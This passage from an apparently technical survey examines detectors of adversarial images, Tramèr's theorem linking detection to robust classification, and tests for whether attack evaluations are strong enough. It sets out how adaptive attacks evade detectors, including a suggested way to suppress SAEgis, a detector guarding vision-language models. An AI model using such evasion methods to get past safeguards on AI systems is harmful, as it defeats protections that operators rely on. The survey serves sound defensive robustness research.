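In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also leave the classifier unchanged, but their second network, the verifier, predicts a label instead of answering "clean" or "adversarial". It starts as an exact copy of the classifier f. During training, an inner attack looks for images that mislead both networks. For an image with true label y and a chosen wrong label r, it searches within 8/255 to

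$$\text{minimise} \quad L\big(f(x'), r\big) \;-\; L\big(g(x'), y\big) \;+\; 0.05\, s(x', r)$$

The first term moves the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second moves the verifier g away from the true one. The last term uses the "activation signatures" of the paper's subtitle. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far selected up to 256 values inside the classifier that best distinguished real members of the class from adversarial images given its label. The penalty s is low when an altered image resembles a real member of class r on these values. The attack takes seven steps, and the outer update then minimises

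$$L\big(g(x), y\big) \;+\; 1.5\, L\big(g(x'), y\big) \;+\; 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big)$$

This trains the verifier to give the true label to both the clean image and the altered one. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the verifier's class probabilities on the clean image are from the classifier's, and so penalizes the verifier for moving from its starting point.

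In use, the classifier chooses a label ŷ and the system computes

$$A(x) = 1 - g(x)_{\hat{y}}$$

where the last term is the verifier's probability for that label. If the classifier labels an altered cat "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.04, the score is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95 for dogs, the system rejects the image. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag 5% of the clean images that the classifier assigns to it. The signatures play no part once training is over.

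Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their system with full knowledge of both networks, and did the same to four simpler detectors. Two of these use only the classifier's outputs. One uses its highest class probability, and the other uses an "energy" score computed from all its logits. The third detector uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how features vary together, and the fourth uses a logistic regression on the classifier's inner values. The table gives the share of successful adversarial images that each detector accepted when the attack had an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

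| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Logistic regression on inner values | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The verifier's figures are averages over three training runs. Two other L-infinity attacks, not used to train the verifier, gave nearly the same results on CIFAR-10, 57.5% and 57.1%. One was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the other started from AutoAttack's images and refined them against the verifier. This suggests that the 57% does not depend on the details of one attack, although all three attacks follow the gradients of the same two networks.

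The verifier's advantage comes from its training. The version trained without the inner attack did no better than the simpler detectors. Its bypass rate was 99.8%, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.01, compared with 0.82 for the full version. None of the four simpler detectors was trained with an inner attack. The table therefore shows the value of adaptive training, but not that a verifier is a better design than, for example, an energy score computed on an adversarially trained classifier.

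Detection was better without the signatures. The bypass rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.1%, and the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.83. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images. They may have weakened the inner attack, which had only seven steps and had to use part of its budget to make the image resemble the target class.

### The size and price of the gain

The 57% bypass rate probably understates how often an attacker can bypass the verifier. Each test image had one target class chosen in advance, but an attacker who wants any wrong label can try all nine wrong classes and keep the best result, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the class detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also did not report an attack with selective or orthogonal steps.

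Under a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, the verifier let through 95.6% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. It had trained only on L-infinity changes, so its robustness might not extend to other kinds of change. The attack also allowed larger changes, since a change of 8/255 to every value of a 32 by 32 image has an L2 size of only 1.74. On STL-10, the bypass rate was only 37.6%. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 by 96, and at that size the same change has an L2 size of about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively small. The size of the change may therefore explain much of the difference in bypass rates, but separating the two causes would require a test with matched limits.

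Adversarially trained classifiers have a similar limitation, since training against one kind of change to an image may not protect them against others. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests such classifiers on twelve kinds of change. One trained on L2 changes labelled 84.0% of images correctly under an L2 attack, but only 7.6% under an L-infinity attack. One trained on L-infinity changes labelled 58.4% correctly under L-infinity and 81.7% under L2, but it labelled just 13.2% of images correctly under all twelve attacks.

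The verifier was also less accurate than the classifier on the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, at 85.7% compared with 93.4%. The system reports the classifier's label, so users do not see the verifier's mistakes directly. But on at least 7.7% of clean images, the classifier is right and the verifier is wrong. A threshold that flags only about 5% of clean images therefore has to accept some on which the two labels differ, and adversarial images can pass in the same way. A more accurate verifier would allow a stricter threshold.

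The whole system flagged 5.55% of clean images, so it accepted and correctly labelled at least 88%, and it stopped 43% of the attacks. The 2017 classifier by Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images attacked with twenty steps of PGD. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it probably favours the verifier, which was tested against only one target class per image and only on images that the system's classifier had originally labelled correctly. The older classifier also correctly labelled the attacked images that it withstood, whereas the verifier's system only rejected the ones it caught.

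### Whether the verifier is a robust classifier

The verifier's training is effectively adversarial training of a classifier. The outer update trains it to give altered images their true label, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the version with the highest average accuracy on clean and attacked images. The main difference from the usual method is that the inner attack must also fool a second, fixed network. Used alone as a classifier, the verifier would have 85.7% accuracy on clean images and some resistance to attack.

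Using it as a verifier still has practical advantages. The system keeps the more accurate network's labels for the clean images it accepts, and a defender can add the verifier to a classifier already in use. But the system's ability to detect attacks depends on the verifier's robustness. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as "dog" but the verifier still classifies it as a cat, the verifier assigns "dog" a low probability and the system rejects the image. An attacker only needs to raise that probability enough to pass the threshold, even if "dog" isn't the verifier's most probable label. Researchers would have to compare the pair with the verifier alone under the same attack to find out whether the pair is more secure, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far give the verifier's own accuracy only for clean images.

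The class detectors of Yin and colleagues also come close to being a robust classifier. Their generative version already assigns labels, and Tramèr and colleagues suggested that it might improve if the detector for the true class also learned to accept altered images of that class. This change would remove the asymmetry and turn the method into ordinary adversarial training with one network per class. RADAR's detector never predicts a label, but Tramèr later proved that if even this kind of detector is robust, then a robust classifier also exists.

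## A proof that ties detection to robust classification

The detectors trained on adaptive attacks came close to being robust classifiers, and a theorem connects detection and robust classification in general. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that one can use a detector that withstands changes of size ε to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 equally well. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but the theorem lets researchers compare the robustness claimed for a detector with the long record of attacks on robust classifiers.

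By the theorem, claiming a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is equivalent, apart from computing time, to claiming a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. Most researchers in 2022 would have doubted the classifier claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. They would have found the detector claim harder to judge, because no detector had lasted long enough to serve as a baseline.

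### Robust risk with and without rejection

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one function f, which returns either a label or ⊥, the symbol for a rejection. Let x be a randomly drawn natural image, y its true label and d a distance between images. The ordinary risk R(f) is the probability that f(x) differs from y. For a classifier that cannot reject, the robust risk is the probability that a wrongly labelled image exists within the budget:

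$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr\big[\, f(x') \neq y \;\text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \epsilon \,\big]$$

With rejection, the attacker needs an image that f both accepts and mislabels:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \Pr\big[\, f(x) \neq y, \;\text{ or } f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \epsilon \,\big]$$

The condition on f(x) counts the rejection of a clean image as an error, so a system that rejects everything has a risk of 100%. For example, if a system mislabels 5 of 100 clean images and rejects another 5, and an attacker can find an accepted, mislabelled image near 20 of the other 90, the robust risk with detection is 30% and the robust accuracy is 70%. Unlike the bypass rate, this risk includes the detector's false alarms and the classifier's mistakes on clean images.

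### Building the classifier

The new classifier uses the detector as it stands, without any further training. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it does the following:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
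3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

If the detector is robust at distance ε on a natural image x, it gives x its true label y and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. Suppose an attacker changes x into an image x̂ at most ε/2 away.

If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

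$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be y as well. The classifier is therefore right about every small alteration of every image on which the detector is robust, and its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is no lower either, because it keeps every label that the detector accepts.

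The search makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, it covers changes of up to 4 in each of 3,072 whole-number pixel values, which gives nine options per value and about 10²⁹³¹ images in total. Gradient descent would be much faster but might miss every accepted image, and the proof needs a search that is guaranteed to find one if it exists.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Turning one into the other takes three errors, so a receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one, for example by reading 110 as 111, the nearest valid message. Natural images correspond to valid messages, and adversarial images to corrupted ones.

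The factor of two also fits the MNIST result of Yin and colleagues, whose detectors still worked at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where no classifier can be robust. The theorem allows this because such a detector implies only a classifier that is robust up to 0.25.

The theorem extends some known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high robust risk at some distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have at least that robust risk at 2ε. The paper prints ε/2 instead of 2ε, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to train do not carry over, because the theorem guarantees only a slow classifier.

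### The way back, and its cost in clean accuracy

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Suppose the attacker moves a natural image x to x̂, up to ε away, and this detector accepts x̂. Then the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as x̂. That includes the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x. If the classifier is robust on x, it gives the midpoint x's true label, so it gives x̂ that label too.

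Tramèr states this for any distance, but the proof requires a midpoint between two images. L2 and L-infinity distances provide one, but some others do not. For example, if the distance is the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in one pixel have no midpoint, because no image can be half a pixel away from both. The theorem in the other direction does not have this problem.

In the converse construction, a detector built from a robust classifier correctly labels a clean image only if the classifier is robust on it, so the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the leading CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 correctly labelled 93.7% of clean images and 73.7% under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it would be robust at 16/255 for those 73.7% of images, but it would reject or mislabel the other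 26% even without an attack.

### What fourteen detectors claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Some papers gave only an AUC, which says too little about errors at any one threshold, so he chose papers that reported either a robust error or pairs of false positive and false negative rates. The false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector accepts. From these he computed

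$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - \big(\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R\big)$$

where R is the system's error rate on clean images. The sum counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it, so the true claim may be higher.

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for instance, had a clean error of 5%. At a false positive rate of 20%, it missed at most 19% of adversarial images with an L2 budget of 4. Since 1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%, the theorem implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

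The table gives all the CIFAR-10 claims. NIC is a detector by Ma and Liu that checks the network's inner values.

| Detector | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Half the budget | Best classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 0.85 | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
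| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 2.0 | 10% |
| NIC | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% |

Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, although none of the papers claimed one. Tramèr recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed it as a warning sign when the method in a mathematical proof seems to give a much stronger result that its inventors never discuss. Most designers of these 12 detectors had tested them only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr suspects that the rest used adaptive attacks that were too weak.

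The count of 12 includes some narrow margins. Yu and colleagues' detector implied 7% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 13/255 when the best classifier had 5%, a gap too small to mean much given how rough the bound is. At the other extreme, Raghuram and colleagues claimed 74% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9. The average digit is closer than that to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another, leaving an ordinary image with nothing for a detector to find.

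The check can expose an implausible claim, but a claim that passes may still be false. The robustness claimed for Roth and colleagues' log-odds test implied a classifier with 66% accuracy at 4/255. That is well below the record of 79%, so the claim passed, but attackers still evaded the test completely.

### The old claims against newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of the old claims might look less extreme today. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 by accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has reported one. Its best figure in April 2026 was 73.71%. Another entry, MeanSparse, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

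Two L-infinity claims still imply higher robust accuracy than the best classifiers achieve at 8/255, even though their larger budgets can only make classification harder. Lee and colleagues' detector implies 81% at 10/255, and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's implies 80% at 13/255. NIC implies 96% at 2/255, which exceeds even the highest clean accuracy on the list, 95.2%.

For L2 changes, Wu and colleagues report that the leaderboard's best result at a distance of 0.5 is 84.97%, and that their own model reaches 86.06%. Yin and colleagues' detector implies 90% at 0.85, which also still exceeds the record. Results at 0.5 cannot settle the claims of Feinman, Miller, Raghuram and their colleagues, which are for distances of 1.35 to 2, but Miller's claim would still be remarkable. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 6.7/255 produces an L2 change of 1.45, so the implied classifier would have at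 least 75% accuracy against L-infinity changes of 6.7/255, and would also withstand larger changes concentrated in a few pixels.

The same arithmetic applies to RADAR, the detector that Lapid and colleagues fine-tuned on orthogonal gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 1% of the time on average at a budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. If no attack could do better, the theorem would give a classifier whose accuracy at 8/255 is 94% minus the original classifier's clean error. This accuracy would beat the current record unless the clean error is above about 19%, which is very high for CIFAR-10. If the success rate were 17%, which the attack reached against some of the detectors at smaller budgets, the accuracy would be 78% minus the clean error, which would not be implausible. The theorem gives a second reason, besides the designers' own odd measurements, to think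 that their attack missed many adversarial images.

### Certified defences

Weak attacks cannot inflate the results of certified defences, which prove for each image that no change within the budget will succeed. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The detector's proven accuracy was close to the classifier's at half the budget. The detector reached 37% at 8/255, compared with 39% for the classifier at 4/255, and 32% at 16/255, compared with 33% for the classifier at 8/255.

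This agreement is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of methods at two budgets, and the theorem does not require it. Extra computation clearly helps certification, since anyone with unlimited time could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. A slow certified classifier far better than today's would therefore not be surprising. The proven figures also come with a large loss of clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a classifier from the same paper by Zhang and colleagues at only 44.7% on clean images.

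Certified classifiers also make the converse practical. If the defender's method proves that no image within ε/2 of the input has a different label, the detector can accept the input without any search. Certification fails for some robust images, so the detector rejects more clean images than necessary. The 2017 classifier whose worst-case bound doubled as a detector already worked this way.

### How much the slow classifier proves

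The argument is weakest on computing time. The theorem does not rule out a robust detector, and it would be no surprise if a robust classifier existed, since human vision seems to be one. Tramèr argues that a robust detector would provide a specific robust classifier without any additional training data. He knows of no way to make image classifiers more robust with unlimited computation, and he cites evidence that the limiting factor is data. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification needs more training data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the failures come from generalizing to new images.

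More recent records weaken this argument a little. Among RobustBench models trained without additional real images, the best 2021 result with one million synthetic images was 64.6%, and a 2024 model trained on 300 million reached 73.7%. Wu and colleagues, who also used synthetic images, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 75.0% with a larger network and five times as many passes through the data. More computation during training has therefore improved robustness somewhat. These results do not test the theorem's classifier, which instead does its extra computation on each new image. A gain of nine or ten points would explain only the smaller gaps in the table, such as Feinman and colleagues' 7 points, and not Miller and colleagues' 45.

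Tramèr's survey also credits some designers with more than they claimed, because it treats results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. A designer who says only that a detector catches images from eleven known attacks has not claimed robustness, and so has not implied an extraordinarily robust classifier. Some of the budgets also seem to be averages. The 2.7 for Feinman and colleagues equals the average distance of their Carlini-Wagner images, and Lee and colleagues' 20/255 is about the average for theirs. The table is best read as showing what would follow if the published numbers held against every attack.

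The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so it applies to text only where such a distance measures the attack. The usual measure for adversarial patches doesn't satisfy it. These patches are visible stickers that an attacker can place anywhere on an image, and researchers usually measure them by the number of adjoining pixels they cover. If one 5 by 5 patch changes the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another changes the bottom right corner, each covers 25 pixels, but a single patch that made both changes would have to cover all 1,024. The size of a combined change can therefore be much larger than the sum of its parts, so the step from x to x′ in the proof fails. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

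### Rejection with a look at the test images

Researchers have mostly used the theorem to cast doubt on detectors, but *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used its converse to design a defence. The defence combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images, altered or not, before training the final model.

Their proof considers the point one third of the way from a clean image to its altered version. Suppose the classifier gives the true label to everything within ε/3 of that point. The altered image is at most 2ε/3 from the point, so it either gets the true label or lies within ε/3 of an image that gets a different label. A detector that rejects images this close to a boundary makes no mistake on it. The guarantee requires only that some classifier be perfectly robust at 2ε/3, whereas an earlier guarantee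 for transduction without rejection required 2ε. The number of training images needed grows linearly with the complexity of the classifier family, while the comparable bound for rejection alone grows exponentially.

However, the defender does not know where the clean image was, and so has to find a classifier whose label stays constant around every point where the intermediate image might be. Such a classifier may not exist for a given batch, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

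The practical version trains adversarially on the training and test images together, then uses PGD to search for a nearby image that the model labels differently. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.9%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues note that this is below 79%, the best classifier accuracy at 4/255 in the 2022 survey, and take it as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. This evidence is weak because the log-odds test passed the same check. In addition, Tramèr proved the theorem for fixed models, but this defender retrains after the attack.

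Retraining also means that the attacker never sees the final model and has to optimise images against simulated copies, which may explain some of the 73.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 72.5% when the test images were left out of training but the attacker was still limited to copies. Palumbo and colleagues report 63.4% in one comparison and 45.8% in another for an adversarially trained model with rejection that was attacked directly. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain would remain if the attacker had the model itself.

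## Telling a robust detector from a weak attack

When an attack finds no adversarial image, either none exists within the budget or the search missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Ma and colleagues' own attack never evaded the full version of their local intrinsic dimensionality detector, yet ordinary high-confidence adversarial images later passed it. Tramèr's theorem can show that a claimed result is implausible, but not how good the attack behind it was.

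In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to one wrong step, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defence usually had to produce the adversarial images themselves, which is harder and corresponds to showing that the theorem is false.

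### Planting an adversarial image

Their binarization test gives the classifier a new last layer with only two classes, and guarantees that some image within the budget gets the wrong one. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Make many randomly altered copies that lie inside the budget, and one that lies exactly on its edge.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the classifier, and record their features at the last hidden layer.
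3. Train a new linear layer on these features to output 0 for the original and the inner copies, and 1 for the copy on the edge. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the designers' own attack on the new network, starting from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that gets a 1.

The copy on the edge is a planted adversarial image, so an attack that finds no adversarial image has missed one that exists. The attack's score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and it needs at least 0.95 to pass.

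For most defences, Zimmermann and colleagues used 999 inner copies and one planted image. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the planted image differs from the original by exactly 8 in each of its 3,072 values, while the inner copies differ by at most about 7.6. All layers but the last are unchanged, so anything in them that misleads gradient descent remains. The new layer's outputs have the same range as the original logits, because some attacks fail when logits are very large or very small.

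Passing the test means little if the planted image is easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also tried 400 random changes to each image and recorded how often at least one succeeded. Adding inner copies or moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted image makes the test harder. The apparent accuracy of a classifier by Mustafa and colleagues had been 32.3% under ordinary PGD, 8.2% under a self-adjusting version of PGD, and 0.7% under an attack called FAB. As the boundary moved closer to the planted image, the two PGD attacks scored worse on the test, while FAB kept a perfect score.

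The test can also be too hard, since finding one planted image may be harder than breaking the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack almost always succeeds. If no settings achieve this, or if random changes do about as well as the attack, the evaluation has failed.

### Regular and inverted tests for detectors

With a detector in place, the attack must find an image that the classifier labels 1 and the detector accepts. In the regular test, the evaluator draws planted images until the detector accepts one. Some attacks copy the features or logits of a clean image from another class, so the evaluator also gives them images to copy that are labelled 1, accepted by the detector and outside the perturbation budget.

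An attack that ignores the detector can pass the regular test, because the detector was tuned for the original classes and may accept nearly everything in the new problem. The inverted test prevents this by planting an image that the detector flags and reversing the detector's answer. The attack then has to find an image that gets a 1 and that the detector flags.

An attack has to pass both tests, and one that ignores the detector should not do well on both. If the detector accepts 90% of the images such an attack produces, the attack would score roughly 0.9 on the regular test and 0.1 on the inverted one.

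### Thirteen evaluations of broken defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of ten classifiers and three detectors, all of which they or others broke. Eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed, including those of all three detectors: the log-odds test, the honeypots, and a 2020 detector by Yang and colleagues that examines the classifier's inner values.

Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences before the test cast doubt on them. The other two are better evidence that the test works, because nobody had yet broken them. The attack used to evaluate the 2020 detector scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. These scores add up to 0.89, about what one would expect from an attack that ignores the detector, as this one did. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that raised the classifier's loss while matching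 the features of a clean image. It scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

The second case was a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues. Their attack on it scored 0.04. The evaluation code had left some of the network's normalisation statistics unfrozen, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After the statistics were frozen and the number of PGD steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack scored perfectly, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to about 1%.

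The test missed two faulty evaluations. In the first, by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked but pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it could correct the classifier's existing mistakes. The test could not expose this flaw because the two-class network always classifies the original image correctly. In the second, for a defence by Zhang and Wang, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

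An attack can break a defence and still score low. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken a defence scored below 0.95, including Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on honeypots. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that someone could find an even better attack on that detector. All thirteen defences were weak, so the results do not show how often the test would fail a good attack on a robust defence.

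The test needs some adaptation for classifiers whose last layer is not linear, and it may be impossible for some generative classifiers. The test should suit RADAR, the detector that Lapid and colleagues trained on orthogonal gradient descent. Planted images would show whether their search was getting stuck, as its results at smaller budgets suggested.

### Warning signs and the advice from 2017

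Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for faults while the attack runs on the real defence. Their indicators include vanished gradients, a loss that is still improving when the attack stops, and an attack that finds a successful image but returns a later, unsuccessful one. Each has a corresponding fix, such as running more steps or keeping the best image found. The binarization test shows only that something is wrong, and Zimmermann and colleagues had to read Sarkar's code to find out what. But their test works for any attack, while the indicators are for gradient-based attacks.

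In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner gave advice that could have prevented much of this trouble. They asked designers to test detectors against a strong iterative attack instead of the fast gradient sign method, and to show that the detector also resists an attacker who knows about it. They also asked for true positive rates at a low false positive rate, results on datasets besides MNIST, and published code.

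Later results support each request. The black borders of MNIST's digits made the principal-component detector look better than it was, and published code let Carlini break the honeypot defense within hours. But a designer can meet the request for an informed attacker and still misjudge the detector, because the attack may be poor.

### Two recent detectors tested on existing attacks

Five detectors from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how far practice has changed. The evaluations of two of them rely on attacks that do not take the detector into account.

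*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the pixel statistics of the earliest detectors. It describes each image with 51 numbers: nine for coarse and fine detail, 39 for the strength and direction of brightness changes, two for edges and texture, and one for the image's distance from a set of normal images. A small classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. It was at least 97.8% accurate when trained and tested on the same attack, and at least 86% accurate when tested on a different one. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a ready-made set of adversarial images called DAmageNet.

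Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable in these features, but it shows much less. Their classifier has the weights

$$w = \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)$$

where φ(x) and φ(x′) are the 51 features of one clean image and of its altered version. It separates these two images, as some linear classifier can for any two different points. The next pair may need different weights, and the defender never sees the clean version of an incoming image. Nor does the proof prevent an attacker from keeping the features nearly constant. Some of them are counts without a useful slope, but an attacker could replace these with smooth sums, as Bryniarski and colleagues did for steganalysis.

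*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* presents SAEgis, a detector that protects a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's inner values as a small number of active features, here at most 64 out of 32,768. The designers picked the 256 features that responded most to adversarial images compared with clean ones. SAEgis counts how many of these are active in each part of an image, averages the counts, and flags the image if the average is too high.

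The best version of SAEgis combines three layers. It caught 97% of the images from three existing attacks when the test images came from the same dataset as those used to build it, and 96% on average when they came from a different dataset. The designers set the threshold to flag 2% of clean images, but that rate did not always hold on a different dataset. In one test, they chose the features and threshold on medical images and then tested on ordinary photographs. SAEgis caught all 100 adversarial images but also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean ones (81.9% precision). With only 100 clean images to set it, a 2% threshold depends on two or three unusual images.

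None of the three attacks tried to suppress the 256 features. The number of active features has no gradient, but the strength of each feature does, so an attacker could probably penalise their total strength.

### Three that faced an informed attacker

Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who designed the verifier in *Learning to Verify*, also designed two of the other detectors. Their detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image with a fixed set of general descriptions and summarises the scores in 43 numbers. These measure how the scores are spread over seven groups of descriptions, how far the scores are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

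The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.99 against attacks that targeted only CLIP's labels, with L-infinity budgets of 0.03 to 0.04 for PGD. When the attacks also targeted the detector, the AUC fell to 0.82 for PGD, 0.79 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.77 for an attack that warps the image. The average across the three attacks was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10.

At a low false positive rate, the detector could catch far fewer adversarial images than you would expect from these figures. In a separate test with ordinary PGD images, a reduced version of the detector had an AUC of 0.95 but caught only 74% of the images at a 5% false positive rate.

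The comparison with older detectors also raises doubts about the attack. Under the same procedure, the Mahalanobis distance kept an AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10, although attackers have completely evaded versions of that detector on ordinary classifiers. An attack that can drive the distance down should give an AUC far below 0.5. CLIP's features may be harder to control than an ordinary classifier's, but a weak attack is the more likely explanation. If the attack is weak, the new detector's 0.79 is also too high. Like the binarization test, running an attack on a detector that others have already broken is an easy way to check the attack's strength.

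A detector that reads a classifier's internal values stops working when its owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem with a detector that measures how similar features from four layers are to one another. When the classifier changes, the defender keeps the part that judges these similarities fixed and trains only small networks that translate the new classifier's features into a form that part can use.

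They tested it against four attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ranging from a single gradient sign step to 100 steps of a self-adjusting PGD. All four attacked almost the same weighted sum of classifier and detector losses that Metzen and colleagues used in 2017.

The transferred detector had a higher overall AUC than one trained from scratch on the replacement classifier, although training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce. This is evidence that detectors can be reused, but weaker evidence that they are robust, because the AUC is averaged over all four attacks and a real attacker would use whichever works best. A single gradient step also has little chance of satisfying two constraints at once. Moreover, the detector was trained only on images aimed at the classifier, and the verifier from *Learning to Verify* let nearly everything through when trained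 that way.

*USAD* revives Grosse and colleagues' batch test but replaces the maximum mean discrepancy with two other statistics. One compares how widely the images' features are spread. The other compares how the features vary when random noise is added to each image. The informed attack uses PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic. The table gives the share of fully adversarial CIFAR-10 batches that each test detected when false alarms on clean batches were limited to 5%.

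| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Informed attack, 10 images | Informed attack, 20 images | Informed attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Larger batches help the defender because small differences that survive in each image add up, an advantage over detectors that judge images one at a time. But the combined test did far better than either of its parts. The two statistics may be hard to satisfy together, or the attack may have optimized the more complicated objective poorly. Yu and colleagues had a similar result with their pair of noise and boundary tests, and a simpler attack then met both criteria. The perturbation budget was also half the usual 8/255.

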